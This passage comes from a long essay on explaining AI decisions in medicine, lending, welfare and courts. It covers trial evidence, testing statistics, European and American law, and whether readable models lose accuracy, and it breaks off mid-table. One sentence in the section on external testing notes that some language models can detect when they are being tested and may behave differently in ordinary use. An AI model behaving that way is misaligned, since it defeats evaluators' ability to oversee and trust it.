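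Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that killed 189 people. A program on the plane relied heavily on a single sensor to measure how steeply the nose was pointing up. When the sensor failed, the program pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know how designers had built the program, because saying that it "believed" the plane was climbing is true but almost useless. A safer design would not have let one faulty sensor bring down the plane.

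People sometimes need such explanations of human behaviour too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But nobody can yet inspect or rewire a brain the way an engineer can inspect and change a program. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people are therefore more responsible for what their programs do than for what other people do, and should normally demand more transparency from the programs. They concede that other considerations can outweigh this demand, for example if it would keep a valuable system out of use.

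They also doubt that explanations in terms of beliefs are always available. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a combination of pixel colours such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

Nobody can translate the network's real basis for its decision into a belief about dogs. A simpler substitute might sound like such a belief, but nobody could check that it matched the real basis.

The crash is good evidence that people sometimes need to know how a system works inside. It is less relevant to neural networks, because engineers wrote the aircraft's program and could point to the bad decision, whereas nobody chose a trained network's individual parameters. London's supporters could also reply that simulating a flight with a broken sensor would have exposed the fault. It would have, but somebody has to think of running that simulation, and an engineer who knows that the program depends on one sensor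 is more likely to.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that AI systems can be as transparent as people but still rejects the conclusion. People's hidden mental processes are fairly stable and similar from person to person, so others have a good idea of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Human prejudice is often predictable, but a model could discriminate in a new way that nobody would know to look for. If Hill is right, testers cannot rely on their experience of human mistakes to decide what to test.

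Testing a model has one large advantage over testing a loan officer. A bank can submit the same application to the model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, without the earlier versions affecting the later decisions.

### A black box on trial

The MASAI trial, in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, is probably the best example of researchers judging a black box by its results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan, as is usual. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists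 and the rest to only one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University, which led the trial, explains that the system also marked suspicious places on the scans. The radiologists could therefore see which places the system had marked, but not why it had marked them.

The cancer news site ecancer reports that in the early results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers were found, with no increase in false positives.

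Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew too fast for it to catch.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
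|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

News reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but the difference was between about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily produce such a gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result only just met that condition. The trial therefore showed that radiologists with AI missed few, if any, more cancers than those without it, and did far less work, but it did not show that they missed fewer. The statistical evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger.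 The rise held for invasive cancers, so harmless early growths are unlikely to account for all of it.

This strongly supports London's position, because nobody had to explain the network to learn that women screened with its help did about as well or better. The trial is weaker evidence about machines that decide alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. It did not include a readable model or a version with fuller explanations, so it can't show whether either would have helped the radiologists do better still.

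### The surgeon with a 90% cure rate

*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a dilemma posed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A cancer patient can choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asks whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. He also thinks people are black boxes to some extent. In his example, reported in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, people recognise a handwritten number without being able to say how.

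If the two cure rates are right for this patient, it is hard to justify refusing her the machine. But a cure rate is an average over the patients in a trial. Suppose the machine cures 90% of familiar patients and only 20% of some unfamiliar kind, perhaps people with a rare anatomy, while the human surgeon cures 80% of both. If s is the share of unfamiliar patients, the machine's overall cure rate is

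0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.9 − 0.7s

This falls to 80% when s is one in seven, as it is in a hospital with 700 patients of whom 100 are unfamiliar.

| | 600 familiar patients cured | 100 unfamiliar patients cured | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 540 | 20 | 560 (80%) |
| **Human** | 480 | 80 | 560 (80%) |

The machine has no advantage in this hospital. In a hospital where a quarter of the patients were unfamiliar, it would cure only 72.5%. A trial with no such patients would still show a cure rate of 90%, which would be correct for the people in the trial.

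If the hospital could recognise the unfamiliar patients and send them to the human surgeon, it would cure 620 of the 700, more than either surgeon could alone. Understanding the machine might help the hospital recognise them, but so might a larger trial that reported results separately for different kinds of patient. The trial would help only if somebody had recorded the characteristic that made those patients different.

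### How many tests are enough

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 cases with no failures, or more if any failed.

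About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial. Even if none of them had experienced a particular disastrous error, its true rate could still be as high as one in 17,700. At that rate, a country that screened a million women a year would have about 57 such errors annually. That uncertainty may be acceptable for missed tumours, because radiologists also miss them, but it would not be acceptable for a system that controlled a power grid, where one failure could harm millions of people.

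Small groups of patients cause a similar difficulty. The figures for interval cancers and sensitivity imply that the AI-supported group had about 420 cancers in all. A subgroup making up 1% of the women would account for only about four of those cancers. If the system missed two, nobody could tell whether it performed poorly on such patients or missed those two by chance.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. If they are not, adding more test cases like them doesn't help.

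### When the test and the hospital differ

Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, also provided a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the places where the model was developed, covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, although Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

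Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. It was a form of logistic regression, not a large network, so it was a black box mainly because its owner kept it secret. The case therefore supports disclosure as well as independent testing. But a hospital could have discovered the problem without an explanation, by comparing the alerts with its own patients' records before any doctor relied on them.

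Models for detecting COVID-19 on chest x-rays failed for a different reason. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks trained on images of infected patients from some sources and uninfected people from others, so a network could get most answers right by learning where an image came from. The networks seemed highly accurate on new images from the same sources but did much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on shortcuts, clues that happened to match the right answer in the training data, such as the letters that technicians put on an x-ray to mark left and right.

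An external test was enough to show that these networks were unreliable. The researchers used saliency maps and other explanation methods to learn why, and their findings suggested that collecting both kinds of image from the same hospitals would fix the problem. Ghassemi and her colleagues could accept this use of explanation, because it helps developers understand a model in general and doesn't require a doctor to trust a map of one patient's lungs. Grote likewise regards opacity as a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work in new places.

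An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work at the new hospital. If every hospital marked its x-rays of infected patients in the same way, a model that relied on the marks would pass every test and fail when the practice changed. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Wider trials and constant checking

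London argues that such failures call for more and better testing. He wants developers to find out when a system fails before anyone uses it, and hospitals to audit it as conditions change. Under such rules, a hospital would have tested the sepsis model on its own records before using it, and developers would have tested the x-ray networks in other hospitals before recommending them to doctors.

But checks during use can be slow. Suppose screening normally misses 20% of cancers, but misses 30% after a clinic buys new scanners. The clinic would need to follow about 110 cancers to have a good chance of noticing the change with a standard statistical test. At the rate in the Swedish trial, that means screening nearly 14,000 women and then waiting up to two years for the missed cancers to appear. The clinic could notice within days if the system began giving far more women a score of 10, but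 it would not know whether the new scores were wrong.

Regulators could keep a public record of every system that passed a trial, with its error rates in the trial and in each place that adopted it, to learn how far to trust a successful trial. If systems for reading scans nearly always performed as well in new hospitals as in their trials, including for small groups of patients, there would be little reason to demand explanations for safety. If many did worse, regulators could test whether explanations help predict failures. One team would predict each new system's failures from its test results alone, and another would use explanations as well.

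Such a record depends on seeing the system's mistakes. A missed cancer is usually discovered, but a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Its model could be wrong about thousands of people like her and still have an excellent record on the loans the bank made. The bank could check by lending to a small random sample of the people its model rejects and counting how many repay. A court could hardly release defendants at random, but researchers can learn something from defendants whom a lenient judge releases and a strict one would have detained. For defendants whom every judge detains, nobody can observe whether the score used to keep them in jail was right.

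## The view that people are owed reasons, in ethics and in law

A defendant may stay in jail because of a score that nobody can prove right or wrong. Many lawyers and philosophers think the court owes him its reasons, even if the score has an excellent record. People use reasons to plan their lives, to answer a case against them and to hold officials to account. But a bank can sometimes justify refusing a loan without understanding its model in any depth, so it matters what each of these arguments for giving reasons would require the bank to know.

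### Knowing the rules

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) compares teachers in Washington, D.C., to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is charged with or what the rules are, so he can't obey them or appeal. In 2009 the city introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify low-performing teachers, and some of the teachers the city fired couldn't find anyone to explain why.

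Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks such people lack what she calls informed self-advocacy. They can't give useful opinions on what the rules should be, adjust their behaviour to meet them, or get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the credit system. She argues that the interest in informed self-advocacy is important and widespread enough to support a right to explanations, if people need explanations to protect that interest and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

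She asks for two kinds of explanation. The first is the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how an official applied it. The second is what people generally need to do to get the result they want. Neither requires the detailed history of a particular decision. A bank could keep a complicated model and describe it with simpler rules, for example that missed payments and high debt count against applicants because people with both default more often.

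Knowing the general rule a program follows can be enough to expose an error. The Australian government used a program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and claims benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. The program divides her income over the year's 26 fortnights, counts $1,000 for each fortnight in which she claimed, and sends her a bill. Anyone who knows the method can see what went wrong. Vredenburgh reports that publicity about the method helped people correct such mistakes without being given details of their own cases.

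However, the Australian method was a single arithmetic division. If a bank's rules only approximate its network, they will be wrong about some applicants, which is Rudin's objection to all such simplifications. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts who know the institution, see many cases and can spot a pattern of mistakes. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to do some of this. After the state tried automating its welfare system, a state senator complained that people whose notices read "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call to find out which signature was missing.

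An expert who had only the bank's simplified rules could not tell which applicants the rules misdescribed. She would also need the bank's records or permission to submit test applications. Vredenburgh's argument therefore requires some insight into the model, although much less than the mechanistic researchers are trying to achieve. Vredenburgh would also rule out an opaque system that left people unable to learn how to comply, when the decision imposes a serious harm or withholds something they are entitled to. She allows vaguer explanations for benefits that people compete for.

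### Rules that make no sense as reasons

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score was grounds for complaint. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

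Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas make a related distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is inscrutable if people can't work out its rules. It is nonintuitive if they can see the rules but not why anyone should follow them. Suppose a bank publishes a points table that takes two points off loan applications submitted after midnight. An applicant rejected because of those two points can follow the whole calculation, but she still doesn't know what the time has to do with repaying a loan.

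The bank might answer that people who apply at night have defaulted more often. That explains why training produced the rule, but many people would not accept it as a reason to treat this applicant worse, since she may work night shifts. So neither a readable model nor a perfectly faithful explanation of a network guarantees an acceptable reason.

Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. This record might show that the bank noticed the midnight rule and kept it because it slightly improved the predictions. A regulator could then ask whether that improvement justified the harm to shift workers. Answering that question would require knowing about the people who built the model and the customers it affects, which nobody could learn from the model alone.

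### Being heard

A trial can reach the right verdict and still be unfair, for example if the judge refuses to let the defendant speak. John Rawls used the term imperfect procedural justice for an account that judges a procedure by how often it gets the right result. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), people who care only about a system's accuracy implicitly rely on this idea. Buijsman contrasts it with Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's view that defendants should be able to present their evidence even when the court does not need it to reach the right result.

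Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Bram Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Berman Chan argues that doctors need to explain a diagnosis in order to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. Seth Lazar thinks people in a democracy must be able to see how those who govern them use power, even when it is used well.

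An official can give someone a fair hearing without knowing how a network works, as long as the official can assess what the person says and change the decision. If the refused applicant explains that her missed payment was a bank error, the analyst only needs to check the record and reconsider. But the hearing is worth little if he has to follow the score whatever she says, or can't tell whether the score already reflects her evidence.

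If Lazar is right, citizens who want to judge how a welfare agency uses its power also need to know the agency's aims, the model's error rates and whom it treats worse. Buijsman thinks this disclosure is valuable but incomplete, because an agency with a generally acceptable system can still reason badly about one family.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, concludes that people need to be able to explain high-stakes decisions, but not necessarily every system that contributes to them. Opaque AI is a problem mainly when its output has nearly the same content as the decision, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan. The person in charge can then do little except agree or disagree with an unexplained output.

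He describes three arrangements that avoid this. One system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then base the diagnosis on test results, which they can explain in the usual way. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, and a positive reading from either could lead to further tests. The women's diagnoses were based on those tests. A health insurer used a model to pay straightforward claims automatically and sent the others to employees, who assessed them without AI. Any customer whose claim failed could therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it.

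This is one of the more practical proposals in the debate because it meets the demand for reasons without solving the black box problem. But an opaque system can treat people unfairly even when employees make the final decision. Suppose two groups of customers file equally sound claims, and employees reject 10% of the claims they read from either group. If the model sends employees 40% of one group's claims and 20% of the other's, the insurer will reject 4% of the first group's claims and 2% of the second's. Every rejected customer may get an honest and sufficient reason without learning that the model was twice as likely to pick out claims from the first group.

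The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm such selection can do. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) report that the tax authorities built risk profiles with a black-box system, which was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. The authorities then told families to repay money they had supposedly claimed by fraud. They owe such a family an explanation of why they singled it out, as well as a reason for the demand. Buijsman's proposal works only if somebody also checks whom the opaque system selects.

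### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, people also have the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

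Neither article mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision, and lawyers argued for years about whether one existed. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely settled the question.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her, a woman asked the agency about her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply to the agency. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say it had made none, and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

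The ruling stops companies from avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. Its effect is less clear when an analyst gives the score some weight but also considers other evidence. A post-hoc explanation can't satisfy Article 22 by itself, because the article requires a person who can reconsider the decision.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

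That suggestion is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it favours methods whose explanations can be exactly true of a black box. Because of the word "actually", a feature attribution that named the wrong data would fail the test, however clear it was. A single counterfactual may not be enough either. If a bank tells the applicant only that she would have passed without a missed payment, she learns nothing about how it used the rest of her data.

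These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The European Parliament was still considering them in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to explanation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

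The right applies even if a person, such as an analyst who consults a score, makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Because the organisation must explain the system's role, a family like those in the Dutch scandal could ask whether a model had selected them for investigation.

Article 86 doesn't require an explanation of how the model works internally. A bank could probably comply by saying that an automated score counted heavily against the applicant, that her missed payments were the main factor, and that an analyst found nothing in her file to outweigh them. The bank might use a post-hoc method to identify the main factor. The article doesn't specify how accurate that method must be, but an explanation that named the wrong factor would hardly be meaningful.

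On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 is already in force, having taken effect on the original date of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that amendments published that July postponed the main rules for the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed provisions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that provisions the amendments did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

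Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Under the amended text (Council of the EU, 2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, and none after that if it doesn't significantly change its existing model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Until courts settle these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

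### Reasons for a refused borrower

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, and saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender need not explain how or why a factor worked against her.

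The official commentary on the regulation already accepts the problem that Selbst and Barocas describe. A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The applicant may therefore learn the true reason for a decision without being able to judge whether it is a good one.

It can also be unclear which reasons are the main ones. Under the commentary, the lender can identify them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose the bank uses the three-term loan formula, which gave the applicant 7 points when she needed 10. The averages below are invented.

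| | Income | Credit history | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The applicant** | 8 | 5 | −6 | 7 |
| **Average of those who only just passed** | 7 | 6 | −3 | 10 |
| **Average of all applicants** | 12 | 8 | −5 | 15 |

She lost most on missed payments when compared with people who only just passed, at 3 points behind. Compared with all applicants, she lost most on income, where she is 4 points behind, and only 1 point on missed payments. The bank could name either as its main reason. Even though the model is completely readable, the main reason depends on whom she is compared with. Shapley values also depend on that choice.

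The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender could not excuse itself by claiming its model was too complicated to explain. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who used them had to be able to check their accuracy. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the form did not list the real one.

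The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has cut back its enforcement, so borrowers can't count on it to press lenders about complex models. But the circulars only interpreted the statute and regulation, which still require specific and accurate reasons, and a borrower can sue a lender that doesn't give them. A post-hoc feature attribution can meet this duty if the lender can show that it identifies the factors that mattered, which may be the hardest part for a large network.

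### Two courts and two secret scores

No comparable statute protected Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in Wisconsin accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the secrecy of the COMPAS formula violated his right to due process, because he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

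In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing, noting that he had seen the scores and could check the answers and criminal record used to produce them. But the court held that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that a judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the scores must warn judges that the weights are secret, that the tool had not been validated on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

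Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used a system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised her pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers whose estimates were low. The software company kept the source code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the estimates with the limited access he had. The district admitted that it did not check them.

In 2017 a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. A teacher could lose her job because of a clerical mistake or a fault in the code that nobody had noticed. The court rejected their other constitutional arguments but allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

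Both scores came from secret calculations, but the Wisconsin court thought it was enough for Loomis to check the inputs, whereas the Houston court wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation. Part of the difference may be that the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, while a low EVAAS score could be the main ground for dismissing a teacher. *Loomis* therefore looks like an early version of Buijsman's position, since the judge had to be able to justify the sentence without the score. But the judge's other reasons don't fully explain the sentence if the score had any influence on it. Warning judges that a score may be unreliable helps little, because they still don't know how far to discount it.

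A post-hoc explanation would have gone beyond what the Wisconsin court required. It would not have addressed the problem in Houston, because a list of reasons produced by the same secret software would not have shown that the software worked correctly. An expert with the data and the code could have recalculated the scores, but she could do the same with a neural network that she didn't understand at all. The Houston court's strict test for secrecy therefore does little to limit how complex the software can be.

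### Gaming and trade secrets

Critics worry that people who know the rules will exploit them. This risk is greater when a rule uses something that only tends to accompany the outcome, rather than a cause of it. If a bank says that lower debt helps, some applicants will pay off their debts and become safer borrowers. But if the bank discloses that it penalises applications sent after midnight, applicants will just send them earlier, and the rule will stop predicting who will repay. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to tell people what causes good outcomes, such as loan repayment, instead of listing the proxies a model uses.

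Her reply works less well for fraud detection, where criminals could learn from a detailed explanation what to hide. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. This protects useful secrets but gives less protection to people whom such systems wrongly flag.

Companies also object that explanations reveal trade secrets. An explanation given to one applicant discloses very little, but many explanations combined may disclose a lot. Three applicants who knew the form of the small loan formula could usually work out all its weights by comparing their figures and scores. Copying a large network would take far more explanations.

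Courts have handled the conflict between secrecy and the right to reasons in two ways. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austria could not give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The Houston court did not make the software company reveal its secrets, but said that a public body might have to stop using a secret score for such decisions. The European approach gives the customer more, provided that the regulator has the time and expertise to examine the model. The American approach avoids that examination but would be harder to apply to private firms, because constitutional due process rights generally bind only the government.

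### Privacy and flattering explanations

An explanation can also expose other people. If a bank justifies a refusal by describing a similar borrower who defaulted, the applicant might recognise her neighbour. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri and colleagues found that explanations that point to influential training records could let an outsider recover much of the training data. Some feature attributions also helped reveal whether a particular person's record had been used in training. Counterfactuals about the applicant's own data are safer, although someone who collected enough of them could still learn much about the model. Privacy is therefore more a reason to choose explanations carefully than to refuse them all.

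The most troubling objection is that a company could choose an explanation because it makes a biased model look fair. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that a program can search for simple rules that closely imitate an unfair black-box model but appear much fairer. In the lending example, a bank that would rather not discuss income could pick the comparison that puts missed payments first, and every number in its letter would still be correct.

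Regulators could make this harder by requiring a bank to choose its explanation method in advance and use it for everyone. They could also check results directly. Vredenburgh points to American employment law, where officials see a warning sign if an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 10% of applicants from one group and 7% from another, the second rate is 70% of the first. The employer may then have to justify its procedure, even if its individual rejection letters sound reasonable.

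Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, goes further and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, because the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from such systems. This is a serious objection to any right that depends on recovering a network's real reasoning. It is a weaker objection to a right to know which data the bank used and what would have changed its decision, because the bank can often find that out by running the model. Checking overall outcomes also can't do everything an explanation can. A bank might approve the same share of applicants from every group and still refuse one woman because someone else's missed payment is in her file. She can correct the file only if the bank tells her that the payment counted against her.

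## Does a readable model give up accuracy?

A readable model would show the refused applicant that a missed payment counted against her, without a separate explanation method. The best reason a bank could give for using a black box anyway is that it predicts repayment better. London's and Rudin's arguments both depend partly on whether black boxes are more accurate. London's charge of "lethal prejudice" applies only where simpler models make more mistakes, while Rudin would ban black boxes only where a readable model is at least as accurate. If a readable model loses no accuracy in some field, supporters of black boxes there need other arguments, such as trade secrets or the cost of expert time.

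### Predicting rearrest and default

The three-rule list from Broward County matched the accuracy of COMPAS, and in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched it with even less information. They fitted a logistic regression to records from the same county to predict rearrest within two years, using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
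| Logistic regression, 2 inputs | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression, 7 inputs | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine, 7 inputs | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |

Police rearrested about 45% of these defendants, so someone who predicted "no arrest" every time would have been right in about 55% of cases.

Matching COMPAS suggests that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy, but it is weak evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. The comparison is also uneven, because Dressel and Farid fitted their own models to Florida's records and COMPAS's designers did not. The support vector machine is a better test, because it can learn complicated combinations of inputs that a logistic regression cannot, and it was no more accurate. Rudin cites two other studies, one her own, in which readable models predicted recidivism about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods,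 across many types of crime and definitions of recidivism. All the models in the table were wrong for about a third of the defendants, so a court could reasonably decline to use any of them.

The best-known comparison for credit is a contest that the scoring company FICO ran in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data. She had a stake in the outcome and gives no figures, but the organisers had not expected a readable model to compete, so they are unlikely to have designed the contest to favour one.

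### Benchmarks on tables

Most larger comparisons use AUC, which for loans is the chance that a defaulter gets a higher risk score than someone who repays. Suppose a model gives two defaulters risks of 40% and 20%, and three people who repay risks of 30%, 15% and 5%. The first defaulter scores higher than all three people who repay, and the second scores higher than two of them. That is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

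The black-box model most often used for tabular data is a set of boosted trees, hundreds of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but a black box could still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

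Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce AUCs from the documentation of the software package that includes the explainable boosting machine, the modern additive model.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

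The additive model does at least as well as the others on every task, but the figures come from its own developers. On heart disease, the boosted trees did worse than even logistic regression, which suggests poorly chosen settings or too little data. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the additive model on the same task, it scored 0.887, so its small lead there may be due to chance.

Selbæk and Hammer found that black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 on eight datasets, including ones on diabetes, spam and wine quality, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. They attribute the gap to combinations of inputs, which their additive model could not represent. An additive model that included pairs of inputs, as the explainable boosting machine does, might have narrowed the gap. But the gap could also be larger than it looks, because 0.917 is the average of four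 kinds of black box, and a developer would pick the best one for each task.

Tabular foundation models may be more accurate than boosted trees. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions about a new table after reading some examples from it. According to AIMultiple, an industry analyst, one such model, LimiX-2, had an average AUC of 0.855 on medium-sized tables that mixed numbers with other kinds of data, compared with 0.834 for the best older method, a form of boosted trees. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copies a public leaderboard from June 2026, puts the best boosted trees 253 Elo points behind the foundation model TabPFN-3 on 36 small datasets. Under this rating system, which is also used in chess, that gap implies that TabPFN-3 would win about 81% of comparisons, though perhaps by tiny margins. These sources are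 weaker than a published study, but if they are right, an additive model that only matches boosted trees is less accurate than the best black box.

### What a gap of 0.017 could mean

An AUC of 0.917 instead of 0.900 means the model ranks 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. Banks decide about individual applicants, so the practical effect depends on where they set the threshold.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them would default. Suppose also that the scores of those who would default and those who would repay follow two bell curves of the same width. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are:

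AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The distance is 1.81 for the additive model and 1.96 for the black box. If the additive model's threshold is set to refuse 10% of the people who would repay, the bank can use the black box's advantage in either of two ways.

| | Additive model | Black box, used to avoid defaults | Black box, used to approve more people |
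|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 702 | 751 | 702 |
| Creditworthy people refused | 900 | 900 | 690 |

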